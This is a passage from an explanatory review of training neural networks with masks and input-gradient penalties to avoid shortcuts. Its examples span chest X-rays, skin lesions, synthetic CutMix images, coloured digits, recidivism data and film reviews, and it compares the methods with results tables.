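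The overlap score compares a map's highest-ranked pixels with the mask, taking as many pixels as the mask contains. It is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them, so a perfect score is 1. The scores below are for input gradients.

| Method | Hospital: AUC | Overlap | View: AUC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
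| Activation difference | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the hospital task, activation difference and GradMask improved both the AUC and the map. But training on shuffled images raised AUC the most, and it made the map slightly worse. On the view task, activation difference raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 but lowered the overlap, while GradMask produced the best maps but its network did no better than guessing. Across all seeds, Viviano and colleagues found no reliable relationship between overlap and AUC on either X-ray task, though they did find one on a synthetic dataset where the shortcut was a small box in a corner.

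Their explanation is that the cause of poor generalisation may not be confined to particular regions of the image. A network can learn a filter from inside the mask that also responds to similar patterns outside it, so its map spreads beyond the mask even if it learned nothing there. A shortcut can also lie inside the mask, for example if the hospital's equipment changes the look of the whole image. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital.

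The results say less about Ross and colleagues' penalty than about the other methods. It hardly moved the maps, so it can't show what happens when the maps improve. The search for its strength stopped at 10, while Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, and the penalty may simply have been too weak. (Strengths aren't strictly comparable between networks.)

The overlaps on the view task are also so low that a relationship would be hard to see. If a mask covers a share $s$ of the image, a random map has an expected overlap of about

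$$\frac{s}{2-s}$$

which is 0.05 for a box covering 10% of the image and 0.11 for one covering 20%. Most of the networks may have had maps little better than random. Viviano and colleagues themselves warn that they used small samples and unusually large shifts, all in medicine, and that it is too early to conclude that no relationship exists.

Heo and colleagues showed that a small gradient doesn't guarantee that a network ignores the masked region. Later methods that also limit the network's response to larger changes in that region did better on ISIC than the plain gradient penalty. So the mask can be useful even where the saliency map is a poor guide to whether it has worked. But these results come from shortcuts with a clear location, so they don't answer the objection that many shortcuts have none.

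### Where do masks come from?

The pneumonia boxes took the most work of any annotation source, because an expert had to mark each image. The sugar beet leaves took much less, because the physiologist's one decision applied to every image and the only remaining job was to separate leaf from background. But experts can't always say what the right evidence is. Schramowski and colleagues note that in the early stages of the leaf disease, even a specialist can't be sure what a valid explanation would look like.

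Software can draw some masks. For ISIC, Rieger and colleagues divided each image into segments of similar colour and marked the segments whose colour was far from typical Caucasian skin. On darker skin, this rule could mark the skin itself. It also has trouble with patches close to skin colour, and the trained network seemed to ignore those patches less reliably.

Annotated regions could also come from recordings of where people look. In *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026) include gaze regions among the manual annotations that limit earlier methods. They describe Ross and colleagues' penalty as using such data, although the masks in the original experiments marked known shortcuts.

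Nagano and colleagues get masks without annotation by keeping track of how they made each synthetic training image. CutMix, for example, pastes a rectangle from one photo into another, so the program knows which photo every pixel came from. If $M$ is 1 on the pixels from photo A and 0 on those from photo B, and $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the scores of the two photos' classes, the penalty is

$$\left\|(1-M)\odot\nabla_x z_A + M\odot\nabla_x z_B\right\|_2^2$$

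Each class's score should then depend only on pixels from its own photo. In another version, a generative model edits the background of a photo according to a text prompt, and the mask marks the pixels that changed a lot. A third version mixes the moving skeletons of people from different videos.

| Task | Synthetic data | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Locating birds, VGG16 | 62.3 | 65.1 |
| Locating birds, vision transformer | 91.5 | 92.1 |
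| Locating actions in video | 38.0 | 39.7 |
| Classifying 200 kinds of bird | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| Classifying wild animals | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| Waterbirds | 71.4 | 80.7 |

The first two rows give the share of birds located correctly, averaged over three levels of strictness. The third row gives average precision, and the rest give classification accuracy. Most of the gains are small, except on Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut and a penalty on it ought to help most. At the strictest level, the share of birds that the VGG16 network located correctly fell from 28.6% to 23.1%.

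A control experiment on locating birds supports the claim that the masks matter. The VGG16 scored 60.5 with random masks and 61.1 with a penalty on the whole image, both below the 62.3 it reached with no penalty. The masks don't have to be exact, though. Many masks from edited photos included leftover background in the target region, and growing or shrinking that region by 30% lowered accuracy by less than one point.

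However, a CutMix mask shows which photo each pixel came from, not whether the pixel is relevant. Training with the mask teaches the network to ignore the other photo, but the network can still use the water behind a gull, because the water is in the gull's own photo. The edited photos avoid this because someone wrote a prompt that changes the background and leaves the bird alone. A person still has to specify what should matter, but with one sentence instead of thousands of masks.

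### Shortcuts without a region of their own

A mask over an object can't make the network use the object's shape and ignore its colour. Rieger and colleagues gave each class of MNIST digits its own colour in training and inverted the colours in the test images. A standard network and one trained with the input-gradient penalty both classified 0.2% of the test images correctly.

Contextual decomposition reached 31.0% accuracy, which is better than guessing (10%) but far from solving the task. It improved on guessing because it can score groups of pixels separately from single ones. A single pixel shows colour but not shape, so the penalty pushed the contributions of randomly chosen single pixels towards zero and did not restrict larger groups. Converting the images to greyscale would remove the colour shortcut entirely, as Rieger and colleagues acknowledge, so a penalty is useful only where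 no such conversion exists.

Tabular data have the same problem when inputs are correlated. Rieger and colleagues trained networks to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among those who did not, the networks wrongly labelled 47% of black defendants and 22% of white defendants as high-risk. Hiding race from the network changed these rates only to 44% and 23%, since other inputs, such as age, have different distributions in the two groups. Training the network to give race and its interactions more weight, rather than to ignore them, lowered the rates to 39% and 20%.

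Text seems well suited to masks because a rule can find every occurrence of a word. Rieger and colleagues planted three shortcuts in film reviews and trained an LSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word, to classify the reviews as positive or negative.

| Planted shortcut | No penalty | Contextual decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| "text" in positive reviews, "video" in negative | 56.6% | 75.4% |
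| "the" in one class, "a" in the other | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "she" in positive reviews, "he" in negative | 64.2% | 78.0% |

The penalty helped every time, but this test didn't include the input-gradient penalty, which also helped in Ghitu and colleagues' similar test with planted names. Contextual decomposition may also be hard to apply to newer language models because it needs separate rules for each type of layer. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) warns that this could prevent its use on networks based on attention, the mechanism BERT uses to relate words to one another.

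In both sets of experiments, the shortcut was a word that the researchers had inserted. A review's length, topic or style could also predict its label, and a list of forbidden words would not cover those.
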